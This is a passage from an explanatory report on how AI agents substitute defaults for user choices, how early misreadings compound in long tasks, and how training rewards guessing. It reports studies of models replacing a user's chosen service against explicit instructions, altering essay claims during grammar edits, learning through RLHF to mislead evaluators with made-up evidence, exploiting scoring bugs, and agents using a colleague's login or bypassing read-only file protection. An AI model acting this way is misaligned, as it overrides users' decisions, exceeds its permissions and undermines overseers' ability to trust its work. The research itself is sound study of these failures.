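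Twist and colleagues also asked the eight models for the initial code of five projects, such as a low-latency trading platform, for which Python is a poor choice because it is slow. Each model answered 100 times per project. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When the models were asked which language would be best, their top recommendation matched the language they had used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

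In the company report *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested newer models in four new software projects and collected 2,430 responses to open-ended requests such as "i need a database, what should i use". Where they could identify a main pick, Claude Code chose Stripe for payments 91% of the time and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release 94% of the time. Its choices also depended on the project. For hosting, it always recommended Vercel for JavaScript projects and usually Railway for Python. In 136 responses (about 6%), it asked a clarifying question instead of picking.

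Someone who asks "what should I use?" wants a recommendation, so most of these picks aren't substitutions. "Add user authentication", another of the prompts, is less clear, because the user may not realize that the agent is also choosing how to do it. Ong and Vikati say they can't tell whether Claude Code favors a tool for its quality or because it appears often in the training data. The defaults seem to come more from the model than from the software around it. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) reports that Ong and Vikati found that recommended libraries changed when a release of Claude Code brought in a new model, but not when only the surrounding software changed.

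A default can also favor the company behind the model. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, gave 13 models tasks that services from several companies could handle. They compared how often each of the ten affiliated models chose services from its own provider, or a close partner, with how often the three unaffiliated models chose the same services. Six of the ten showed a significant preference, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models worked as agents to build a ten-file project, the largest gap grew to 39.2 points. In the strongest case, if the first file used the affiliated provider, so did about 90% of the later files that did unrelated jobs. A developer may well want a single supplier, but the agent's first choice can then determine the supplier for much of the project.

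### When the project already shows the choice

An agent's defaults in an empty project do little to predict what it will do in an established one. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web service and asked four agents to add a function to it, using models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol. Each version of the task left one detail open, such as whether to return a record's ID as a number or as text. With no relevant examples in the project, all four agents had the same default for each of six such details, and followed it in 359 of 360 runs. When the six existing files all did the opposite, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 runs.

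The agents had instructions to follow the project's conventions, and the details were coding patterns, not libraries or services. Still, the agents easily gave up their defaults when the evidence was in files closely related to the new function. They dropped the usual option in 96% of runs when three files dealt with the same kind of record as the function, but in only 4% when the three files dealt with a different kind.

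Agents do worse when they have to search for what the project already has. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 series of five related requests. The reference solutions called functions already in the project, and even the best combination of model and harness failed to call 24.3% of them. On average, agents read 83.6% of the relevant project code for the first request but only 35.4% for the fifth. By then, about half of the series contained a rewritten copy of existing logic, while the share of tests passed had barely changed. Some of the missed functions may have had reasonable alternatives, but the agents also failed to reuse many functions they had written themselves, even though they had read nearly all of them and the request listed them.

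Models sometimes replace a service that the user's code already uses. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe how one of them asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a bug in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech recognition framework. The model rewrote the program to use Google's paid service. The team then tested seven models from 2024. They gave the models code that already used a particular service and asked for a change, such as a bug fix or a translation into Java. In 2.0% of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service without being asked. The rate was 0.3% when the task was to add tests or a feature, and higher when the task involved reworking the existing code.

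Few people noticed the replacements. Zhang and colleagues showed two of these responses each to 50 people with research or programming experience, who accepted the code in 87% of their votes. After the researchers explained what had happened in the Dragonfly case, 66% called the replacement unnecessary and 60% thought it undermined the user's right to choose. But these people were reviewing someone else's code, and a developer who had picked Dragonfly to save money might have spotted the change sooner.

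### When the user states the choice

Zhang and colleagues also tested telling the models to keep the original service, using a smaller set of prompts, many of them chosen because they had triggered replacements before. The average replacement rate fell from about 30% to 10%, so the models still sometimes overrode an explicit instruction.

The newer agents that Zhu and colleagues tested followed instructions more often. When all the existing code went against what the user wanted, a written rule that took priority over that code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. Showing the agent a snippet of the desired code, without a rule, succeeded in only 38. Given a snippet with text IDs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the numeric IDs in the existing files instead in all 15 runs. People often explain what they want by giving an example, so to the user this would look like the agent overriding their choice, though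 the agent may have treated the snippet as a loose illustration.

In larger projects, an instruction may be one of dozens in a file. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes between agents that didn't notice a constraint, agents that misunderstood it, and agents that understood it but put another goal first. Only a misunderstanding is a wrong guess about what the user meant. *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes agents that overlook a project's written rules from agents that favor common patterns in the nearby code. Instruction files also go out of date, so obeying them isn't always right. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) advises users to tell agents to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the instruction file, and to have them report each conflict.

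### Light edits that change the writing

A person who asks for a grammar check has already chosen their words. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the first drafts and comments to three models, with instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

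Even with minimal edits, the models used 31–56% fewer pronouns and 40–87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed such word categories by less than 5%. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, reversed the first claim by writing that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and deleted "perhaps" from the second. The expert comments may have prompted larger changes than the instruction allowed, but the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models edited without those comments.

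AI writing assistance can change how readers see the writer. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. A model then produced its own version from the writer's paragraph, notes or numerical rating, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 4.5 points more extreme and 3.7 points less angry. They also made writers seem better educated and richer. The average shift was about half as large when the model rewrote a full paragraph as when it had only a rating.

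The writers disliked some of these effects in principle. They rated the acceptability of AI making their views seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. Yet they edited 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred them to their own 63% of the time. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such distortions didn't reliably change how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the distortions is unlikely to explain this behavior. But the warnings were general, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", and didn't show writers what had changed in their own paragraph, so a writer could believe the warning and still think that paragraph was fine.

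It's also hard to put a personal style back into a text that AI has drafted. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apologies to sound like themselves. By a computer measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote unaided, although the participants thought the edited texts represented their style just as well as their unaided writing did. The measure may pick up traits that the writers don't care about. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants reworded AI suggestions to keep their own voice but often kept the framing.

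Some people do notice when a model's writing doesn't sound like them. In a trial of 100 people by Abdulhai and colleagues, those who had a model write much of their essay found it less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI found theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result. Participants chose how much to use the model, so those who used it heavily may have cared less about their voice to begin with.

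*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that models favor continuations like "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room", even when the user writes in African American English. It cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to decide for themselves when a model used the dialect.

### How a common habit becomes a guess about the user

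A model first learns from a huge body of text and code in which some tools and phrasings appear much more often than others. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Raters tend to prefer answers the model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct, according to research summarized in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). This tendency is called typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that models that grade other models' answers also rate predictable text higher.

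A mild taste for the familiar can have a large effect. Suppose that answers A and B are equally good, and that raters give a bonus that grows with the logarithm of an answer's original probability. A common training method rewards high ratings and penalizes departures from the original model. Its ideal result is

new odds of A over B = (old odds of A over B)^*k*

where *k* is greater than 1 and increases with the size of the bonus. If the model originally chose A 70% of the time and *k* is 3 (both numbers are invented), it will now choose A 93% of the time. Most users' habit has become nearly everyone's default.

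In real training, the loss of variety has been traced to more than one source. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced it to training on preferences, and a case in which one stock story pattern came from 3,053 stories in a model's later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples can leave a model either too uniform or too varied.

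Ideas about good practice probably add to the effect. Style guides recommend confident, formal prose, so a model may treat "perhaps" as a flaw to fix. These influences all shape what the agent expects a user to want. The evidence outweighed that expectation when every file in Zhu and colleagues' project contradicted it, but a single "perhaps" is weak evidence that the writer wanted to sound unsure.

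Popularity doesn't explain every default. Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the cloud market, but Zhang and colleagues found it in only 2% of the code that models wrote for cloud hosting. The defaults that Zhu and colleagues measured were also the simplest ways to write the code, so agents might have settled on them even if the ratings were unbiased.

### Telling expertise from substitution

Many users are better off with the default. Twist and colleagues point out that popular, well-maintained libraries tend to give more reliable code, and that Python is easy to read. In real projects, agents seem fairly careful about what they add. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that the new libraries they added were mostly for testing and development, not for the finished product. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the writers who preferred the AI's paragraph had already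 done the work of writing their own, and just over half of them said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

One way to check whether a model's choice reflects expertise is to compare it with what the model advises. An expert who recommends C++ for a trading platform and then writes it in Python isn't exercising judgment, and the older models contradicted their own advice in this way in 33 of 40 cases. Another way is to see what makes the choice change. A choice based on expertise should vary with the needs of the project, as Claude Code's choice of hosting did, but not with which company made the model.

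Neither check shows whether the user welcomes the result. To find out, researchers would need to record what people want before the agent starts, show them exactly what it changed and why, and let them undo it. If most people keep the change and still want it a few months later, the agent's choice was probably better than theirs. If they keep it only when nobody points it out, the agent replaced their choice with its own. Zhang and colleagues pointed out the change to people with no stake in the code, and Röttger and colleagues didn't show the changes to the people they studied, who did have a stake in the text.

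## Step-by-step traces of how an early misreading spreads

The experiments described so far mostly tested one choice at a time, such as which file to delete or which library to use. A long task involves dozens of choices, many of which depend on earlier ones. An agent that misreads the request near the start may spend the rest of the run building on the misreading.

### One misreading in a coding task

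In an invented example, a developer at an office supplies company tells an agent to "add a late fee for overdue invoices". Most customers have 30 days to pay, but a few large ones have 60. The developer means invoices past the customer's own deadline. The agent sees each invoice's issue date, doesn't open the file that lists payment terms, and notes in its reasoning that "overdue" probably means more than 30 days after issue.

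The agent writes a short function, is_overdue, that applies the 30-day rule. At this point the rule would be easy to change. The agent then writes code to calculate the fee, show a warning on the customer's account page and schedule a reminder email. All three use the function, so the agent never has to think again about what "overdue" means.

Next the agent writes tests. One checks that the program adds a fee to an invoice issued 31 days ago, and another checks that it adds none to an invoice issued 29 days ago. Both pass, because the agent based the tests and the code on the same reading. Such tests can still catch slips in the code. But to catch this misreading, a test would need a customer with 60 days to pay, and the agent doesn't know that any exist.

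The transcript now exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the harness has the model write a summary and continue from it. The summary includes the line "Invoices are overdue 30 days after issue", without the "probably", and may leave out the developer's original wording. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists summaries that lose information among the causes of failure in long tasks.

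Finally, the agent delegates the reminder email to a helper agent, with instructions to write to customers whose invoices are more than 30 days old. The instructions are clear, so the helper has no reason to ask a question. The main agent reports that the late fee is working and all tests pass. A month later, the company charges late fees to its largest customers, even though they haven't paid late.

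Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give a formal account of how a misreading becomes fixed. An assistant starts with a set of things the user might want, and each exchange rules some of them out. In slightly simplified notation, the set that remains after exchange *i* is

*X*ᵢ = {*x* : *m*ⱼ(*x*) = 1 for every *j* ≤ *i*}

where *m*ⱼ(*x*) is 1 if the intent *x* fits the assistant's interpretation of exchange *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The set can shrink but never grow. In their example, a traveler says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records that the flight should leave before 6 p.m. However well it handles the traveler's other wishes, it can no longer suggest the right flight.

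The traveler will reject whatever it suggests, but the rejection doesn't show which of the earlier interpretations was wrong. Starting again would throw away the correct interpretations too, and might lead to the same mistake. A language model doesn't keep a strict list like this, so a later message could lead the model back to an interpretation it had dropped. But the late-fee agent gets no such message, because the developer sees nothing until the work is finished.

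### What the arithmetic predicts

Suppose an agent makes 20 interpretive choices during a task and gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets them all right is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

About 46% of runs would contain at least one misreading, even though the agent gets nearly every individual choice right. The average run would contain 0.6 misreadings.

Real choices aren't independent. The late-fee agent's account page, email and tests were all wrong because it hadn't checked the payment terms. Suppose instead that the chance of a misreading is 3% after a correct choice but 40% after a misreading. The share of runs with no misreading is still 54%, because the higher chance applies only after a first misreading. But the average number of misreadings per run rises to about 0.9, and runs with at least one contain two on average instead of 1.3.

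Dependence can also make clean runs more common. If a single judgment settled all 20 choices, 97% of runs would contain no misreading and the other 3% would be wrong throughout. The 54% figure is therefore a baseline, not a forecast. Researchers have to go through real runs step by step to learn how errors cluster.

### What agents did after their first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. Of these, 1,851 were computer-use tasks in a command-line terminal, 565 were repairs to real software projects, and the rest were analyses of biological data. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and led it away from any solution.

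The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of the roughly 1,100 runs that contained a first mistake. In 38.5% of these runs, it never noticed the mistake, according to a language model that read its later reasoning. When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
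| Step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

The software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but usually solved the task anyway. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but seldom recovered. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Tests in a software project show when something is wrong and whether a repair worked. Within each kind of task, the recovery rates of agents that noticed their mistake and agents that didn't differed by at most two percentage points.

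This is less encouraging for misreadings than for other errors, because feedback helps an agent recover only if it reflects what the user wants. The late-fee agent wrote its own tests based on its misreading, so they would have failed only if it had abandoned that misreading.

Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent if the run doesn't solve the task but its last step is correct. For example, an agent might break something early on and finish by correctly saving a file. About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs were silent. That includes the runs in which annotators found no mistake at all, about 43% of failures, which are silent by definition. Excluding those runs, the silent share of failures works out from the published figures to roughly 41% for software and 78% for computer use. A silent failure may still be easy for a user to spot, since they may look at more than the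 last step.

Other AI models have trouble finding where a run went wrong. The team turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to identify the first mistake. At best, a model found it in 26.8% of failed software engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. The best came within three steps of the mistake about half the time. The models did better on the much shorter biology runs, where GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. A small model that the team trained on the labeled runs beat the large ones, so the skill seems to be learnable. More capable models have come out since.

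### How much of this is misread intent

Most of the mistakes in this study have little to do with what the user meant. Language models sorted 6,967 of them into categories. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1%, and planning errors another 24.0%. Misreading the goal is one of 11 kinds of reasoning error, which together made up 10.8%. Reasoning and planning errors together made up 46% of first mistakes, compared with 35% of all mistakes. This fits the idea that a wrong belief often comes before the failed commands.

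The list of categories included guessing a wrong default instead of asking about an ambiguous instruction, but the study recorded no cases of it. This is weak evidence that agents rarely make such guesses, partly because two models that sorted the mistakes often disagreed about the narrowest categories. More importantly, a decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. If the late-fee agent had found no record of payment terms, its 30-day rule might not have counted, although the developer would still have been unhappy with it. Some of the failed runs with no marked mistake may have failed because of guesses like this.

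The step-by-step rates also don't prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 95% of steps belong to easy tasks, where 1% of steps go wrong, and 5% belong to hard tasks, where 40% go wrong. Suppose also that no step affects another. A step would still go wrong about 27% of the time after a wrong step and only 2.2% of the time after a correct one. That twelvefold difference is close to the 11-fold and 14-fold differences that Rahman and colleagues found. Their language-model judges did trace many late mistakes back to earlier ones, and the share of mistakes judged to be new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. But the judges were interpreting the traces, and nobody reran the tasks with the first mistake corrected.

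Wang and colleagues describe a type of failure that is closer to misreading. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot, and sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. In one type, the false assumption, the agent treats something that is usually true as always true and doesn't check. For example, an agent told to put a block in a bowl of a different color put a red block in a red bowl, because matching is the more common task. Another agent saw "126 records found" and reported that a shop had 126 reviews, without checking what the records were.

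Many false assumptions are about the world rather than the user. An agent that invents a database column may have understood the request perfectly. Some misreadings, meanwhile, are classed as ill-defined instructions. A user asks for "churned users", meaning customers who have left, and the agent counts everyone who hasn't logged in for 30 days, although the company defines the term differently. The late-fee agent's mistake could fit either category, so the share of false assumptions doesn't measure how often agents guess intent wrong.

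Wang and colleagues argue that long tasks make false assumptions worse because agents commit to them early, reuse them and treat intermediate results as confirmation. This is a sensible explanation of what happened to the late fee, but it is part of their definition of the category and they did not measure it. They found false assumptions in both short and long tasks, while the build-up of earlier errors was mainly a problem in long ones. In one database example, an early table mistakenly included deleted records, and every later analysis reused it. A language model did most of the sorting, and the team checked it against one person's labels on only 40 runs.

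### Conversations that don't recover

Conversations make it easier to test whether early guesses cause later failures, because researchers can control what the user reveals and when. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction was a math problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. A simulated user first asked how long it would be before the boy was ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned how fast he worked, how many snowballs he wanted and how quickly they melted.

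Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given complete. Splitting alone did little harm, since models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1% of their original score. In conversation, the models tended to answer before they had the necessary details, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those early answers even after the details arrived. The gap between a model's better and worse attempts at the same task also more than doubled.

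Repeating the information only partly restored performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in these conversations, 76.6% when the user restated everything in a final message, and 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. Missing information can't explain the 14-point gap between the last two scores, so something in the earlier exchange was still affecting the answers.

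Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the underlying problem is a gap in understanding between user and model, not a lack of ability. A later training study, *Found in Conversation* (2026), gives this some support. It raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, from 44.7% to 71.7% in multi-turn conversations. The correct answers used in training came only from the model's own behavior when it received the whole task at once, so it evidently had much of the ability already.

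Newer models have improved unevenly. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and ran them with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with the complete task to 55.4% in conversation. But on programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93%, whereas GPT-4.1's had fallen from 96.6% to 72.6% in the 2025 study. On tasks that required calling software tools with the right settings, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy still fell from 86.5% to 41.4%.

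Longer reasoning now seems to help too. The two reasoning models in the 2025 study got lost about as badly as the others, but *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on raised scores in long conversations by 7 to 14 percentage points in all five model families tested. The gains were smallest on tests of whether a model avoids acting too soon, the habit that causes an early misreading to persist.

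Chen and colleagues also found that models can act on an idea the user has rejected. In some conversations, the simulated user suggested a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then decided against it. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in the same conversations without the suggestion. Of the errors that appeared only after a rejected suggestion, 60% included the rejected content. Questions that only clarified an existing requirement also lowered accuracy, by 4.4 points. An agent that asks the user to choose between several readings may therefore need to keep the rejected ones out of its later work.

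Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, isolated the effect of the model's own replies, which none of these comparisons does. They took conversations in which the model had done worse than when given the complete instruction, replaced one of its earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had it write the later replies again to the same user messages. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations with a pass-or-fail result, at least one such replacement turned the failure into a success.

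Some of these reversals were probably luck, since the researchers tried about six replies per conversation and a model can answer differently each time it runs. When they repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 72% had the same kind of effect all three times. Still, the result is more direct evidence of causation than the step-by-step error rates, because the researchers changed the earlier reply and kept the task the same.

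Deleting everything the model has written isn't a good remedy, however. When Li and colleagues blanked all the model's earlier replies, 51% of the failed pass-or-fail conversations succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Scores rose by 22 points on the tool-calling tasks and fell by 13 on programming, perhaps because those replies contained code that the model still needed.

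## Training studies: why wrong guesses look like correct work

The models in those multi-turn tests often answered before they had the details they needed, and training may have taught them to do so. Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage rewards something close to, but not the same as, doing what the user meant.

### What each stage rewards

In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and training adjusts it to give more probability to what the writer wrote. After a request to "delete the old draft", a likely continuation is that someone deletes the oldest one. A reply asking which draft to delete becomes likely only if people in the training text often asked such questions.

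In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this stage produces plausible errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The model had learned what a birthday looks like without learning Kalai's.

Their proof links writing statements to judging them. Suppose a model has to sort a list in which half the statements are valid and half are random plausible errors, using only the probability it gives to each. Then, roughly,

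error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated. When facts follow no pattern, it is hard to sort true statements from false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A user's private habits are similar, because other people's writing doesn't show that a particular user always keeps first drafts.

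Later stages, together called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant. In one of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and developers train a second program, a reward model, to predict their ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This rewards what looks right to a rater in the time available. A rater who judges someone else's conversation doesn't know what the user meant but didn't say, so a plausible wrong guess could get the top rating.

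Developers also train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks and passing automatic checks, such as tests run on their code. This can make an agent better at guessing, because when the task description is vague and the hidden tests are specific, it earns the reward only by working out what the task's author wanted. But the agent learns what authors of such tasks usually want, and the tests may not detect anything else it does, such as the extra deletions in the tidying task.

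### Why guessing scores better than asking

Suppose an examiner gives an agent 1 point for deleting the right draft and 0 for deleting a wrong one. If the agent asks which draft the user means, the run ends and also scores 0. An agent whose guess has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

points from guessing and none from asking. Any guess with some chance of success beats the question, even one that is probably wrong.

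Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that marks answers right or wrong and gives nothing for "I don't know". Such tests also give no credit for asking for clarification. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined worked this way, including SWE-bench, which scores a coding agent's patch by whether it passes the tests. They conclude that developers who optimize models for these benchmarks teach the models to bluff, as students do on exams with no penalty for wrong answers.

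They propose that a test should state how confident the model must be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is above *t*. The table scores the drafts under two such penalties. It also assumes that when the agent asks a question, the user answers it and the agent then finishes correctly, with 0.1 deducted for asking.

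| Scoring rule | Guess that is 80% likely to be right | Guess that is 20% likely to be right | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a wrong guess | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong guess loses 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong guess loses 9 points (*t* = 0.9) | −1.0 | −7.0 | 0 |
| No penalty, but the user answers the question | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The first row describes many agent tests, including AM-Bench, where nobody answered the agents' questions. Giving agents a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because agents still gain by guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

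The argument doesn't fully apply to agents. An exam question is over once the student responds, but an agent can ask the user a question, get an answer and continue. If training includes a simulated user who replies, the last row applies and asking can earn a higher reward than guessing. The argument is also about the incentives in benchmarks, and developers may train their models with different rewards.

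Kalai and colleagues leave misread intent out of their definition of an error. In one of their examples, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nothing in the question or the answer shows the mismatch, so the answer doesn't count as an error under their definition. Their scoring argument still applies if an examiner knows which phones the user meant, but their theorem about pretraining offers only an analogy for misread intent.

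Agents might also ask too few questions simply because they trained on complete task descriptions. Tasks with automatic checks need a definite correct result, so task writers may include all the details needed to reach it. An agent trained only on such descriptions would never have needed to ask a question and would have had no practice at noticing missing details. Changing the penalty for wrong guesses would then do little unless the developers also added incomplete requests to the training tasks.

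### How raters may discourage questions

Human ratings could discourage questions even without an exam-style score. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out that raters usually see a conversation and rank possible next replies. A direct answer already looks complete, but a question helps only after the user replies to it. Raters may therefore prefer what the paper calls "complete but presumptuous answers". In the paper's example, GPT-4 and Gemini both answered a question about "football" by assuming that the user meant one particular sport.

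Suppose that 70 out of 100 people who ask such a question mean American football and the other 30 mean soccer. If each person rates only the first reply, the 70 will probably prefer an immediate answer about American football to being asked which sport they meant, so a majority will favor the direct answer. If they rate the conversation after one more exchange, the clarifying question can lead to the right answer for all 100. The raters are honest in both cases, but training on the first set of ratings teaches the model to assume the majority's meaning, which is wrong for everyone else.

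Zhang, Knox and Choi speculate that this is why models rarely ask. To test a different way of labeling, they simulated users who each had a known intended answer and could reply to the model's question. They then preferred whichever first response, a question or a direct answer, led more users to their intended answers. Ties went to the direct answer so that models wouldn't learn to ask needlessly. Three small models trained on these labels scored 4–5% higher at recovering users' intended answers than the same models trained on standard labels.

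The result suggests that ratings based only on the next reply lose useful information. It doesn't show how strongly human raters dislike questions, because no human raters took part. The questions were also short factual ones, whereas a rater might well approve of an agent asking before it permanently deletes a file.

### An experiment on evaluators who accepted wrong answers

Rewarding guesses would explain why agents don't ask, but not why people accept the guesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make wrong answers more convincing. It compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.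 A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests for its problem, 34 on average.

For the reading task, the team used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two AI models' replies to their own prompts. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the team rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They based this on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

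Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question answering then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether the model had had the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
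|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approvals were mistakes. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless. After training, the reading model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the evaluators wrote. In one case, its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. The untrained model's programs typically failed the evaluator's first test.

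When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general. Training reinforced whatever scored well, and features that earned undeserved reward also tended to mislead people, so the effect didn't require the model to intend to deceive.

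These models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators were short of time. A later paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), treats the mechanism as general. It argues that reward models inherit raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, and that the problem gets worse when another language model does the grading. METR's 2025 report on much stronger models, described earlier, found them exploiting bugs in scoring code. So the gap between the reward and the purpose remained, although those models were fooling a program instead of a person.

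None of the wrong answers in the experiment came from misreading the user. The evaluators knew exactly what question they wanted answered but lacked the time to read the passage or test the program properly. Users reviewing a plausible wrong guess have an advantage, because they know better than anyone what they meant. This experiment can't show how well they use that knowledge when they review an agent's work.

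### Long tasks and Kimi K3's "excessive proactiveness"

Training on long tasks could add a further push toward acting without asking. Suppose that an agent stops to ask at 5% of its decisions and that nobody replies. In a task with one decision, it loses 5% of the possible reward. In a task with 20 decisions, its chance of reaching the end is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so it loses almost two-thirds. Training that rewards only finished work would push the agent to stop asking, and the push would be stronger for longer tasks. It would also reward agents for getting around small obstacles on their own. These numbers are invented, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has given a similar explanation for the behavior of its model Kimi K3.

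In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, which announced the model in July 2026, Moonshot AI says K3 can sustain long engineering sessions with "minimal human oversight". In one of the company's tests, models had up to 24 hours to speed up code for graphics chips. Moonshot also lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. Lim and Neo report that the company speculates this proactiveness comes from training on long tasks, and notes that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or when the user's intent is ambiguous. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, one user found Claude Opus better at handling ambiguity and stopping when it should, but hadn't given both models the same work.

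Lim and Neo's results support the description of K3 better than they support the explanation. When asked a question, K3 edited files about twice as often as the next model. In two other tests, different models ranked highest. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's available login when its own failed, and GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get around the protection on a read-only file it needed to edit. On a scale from 1 to 10 for going beyond what the user wanted, the three models had nearly the same averages: 1.53 for K3, 1.50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1.38 for GPT-5.6 Terra. About seven in ten sessions got the lowest score.

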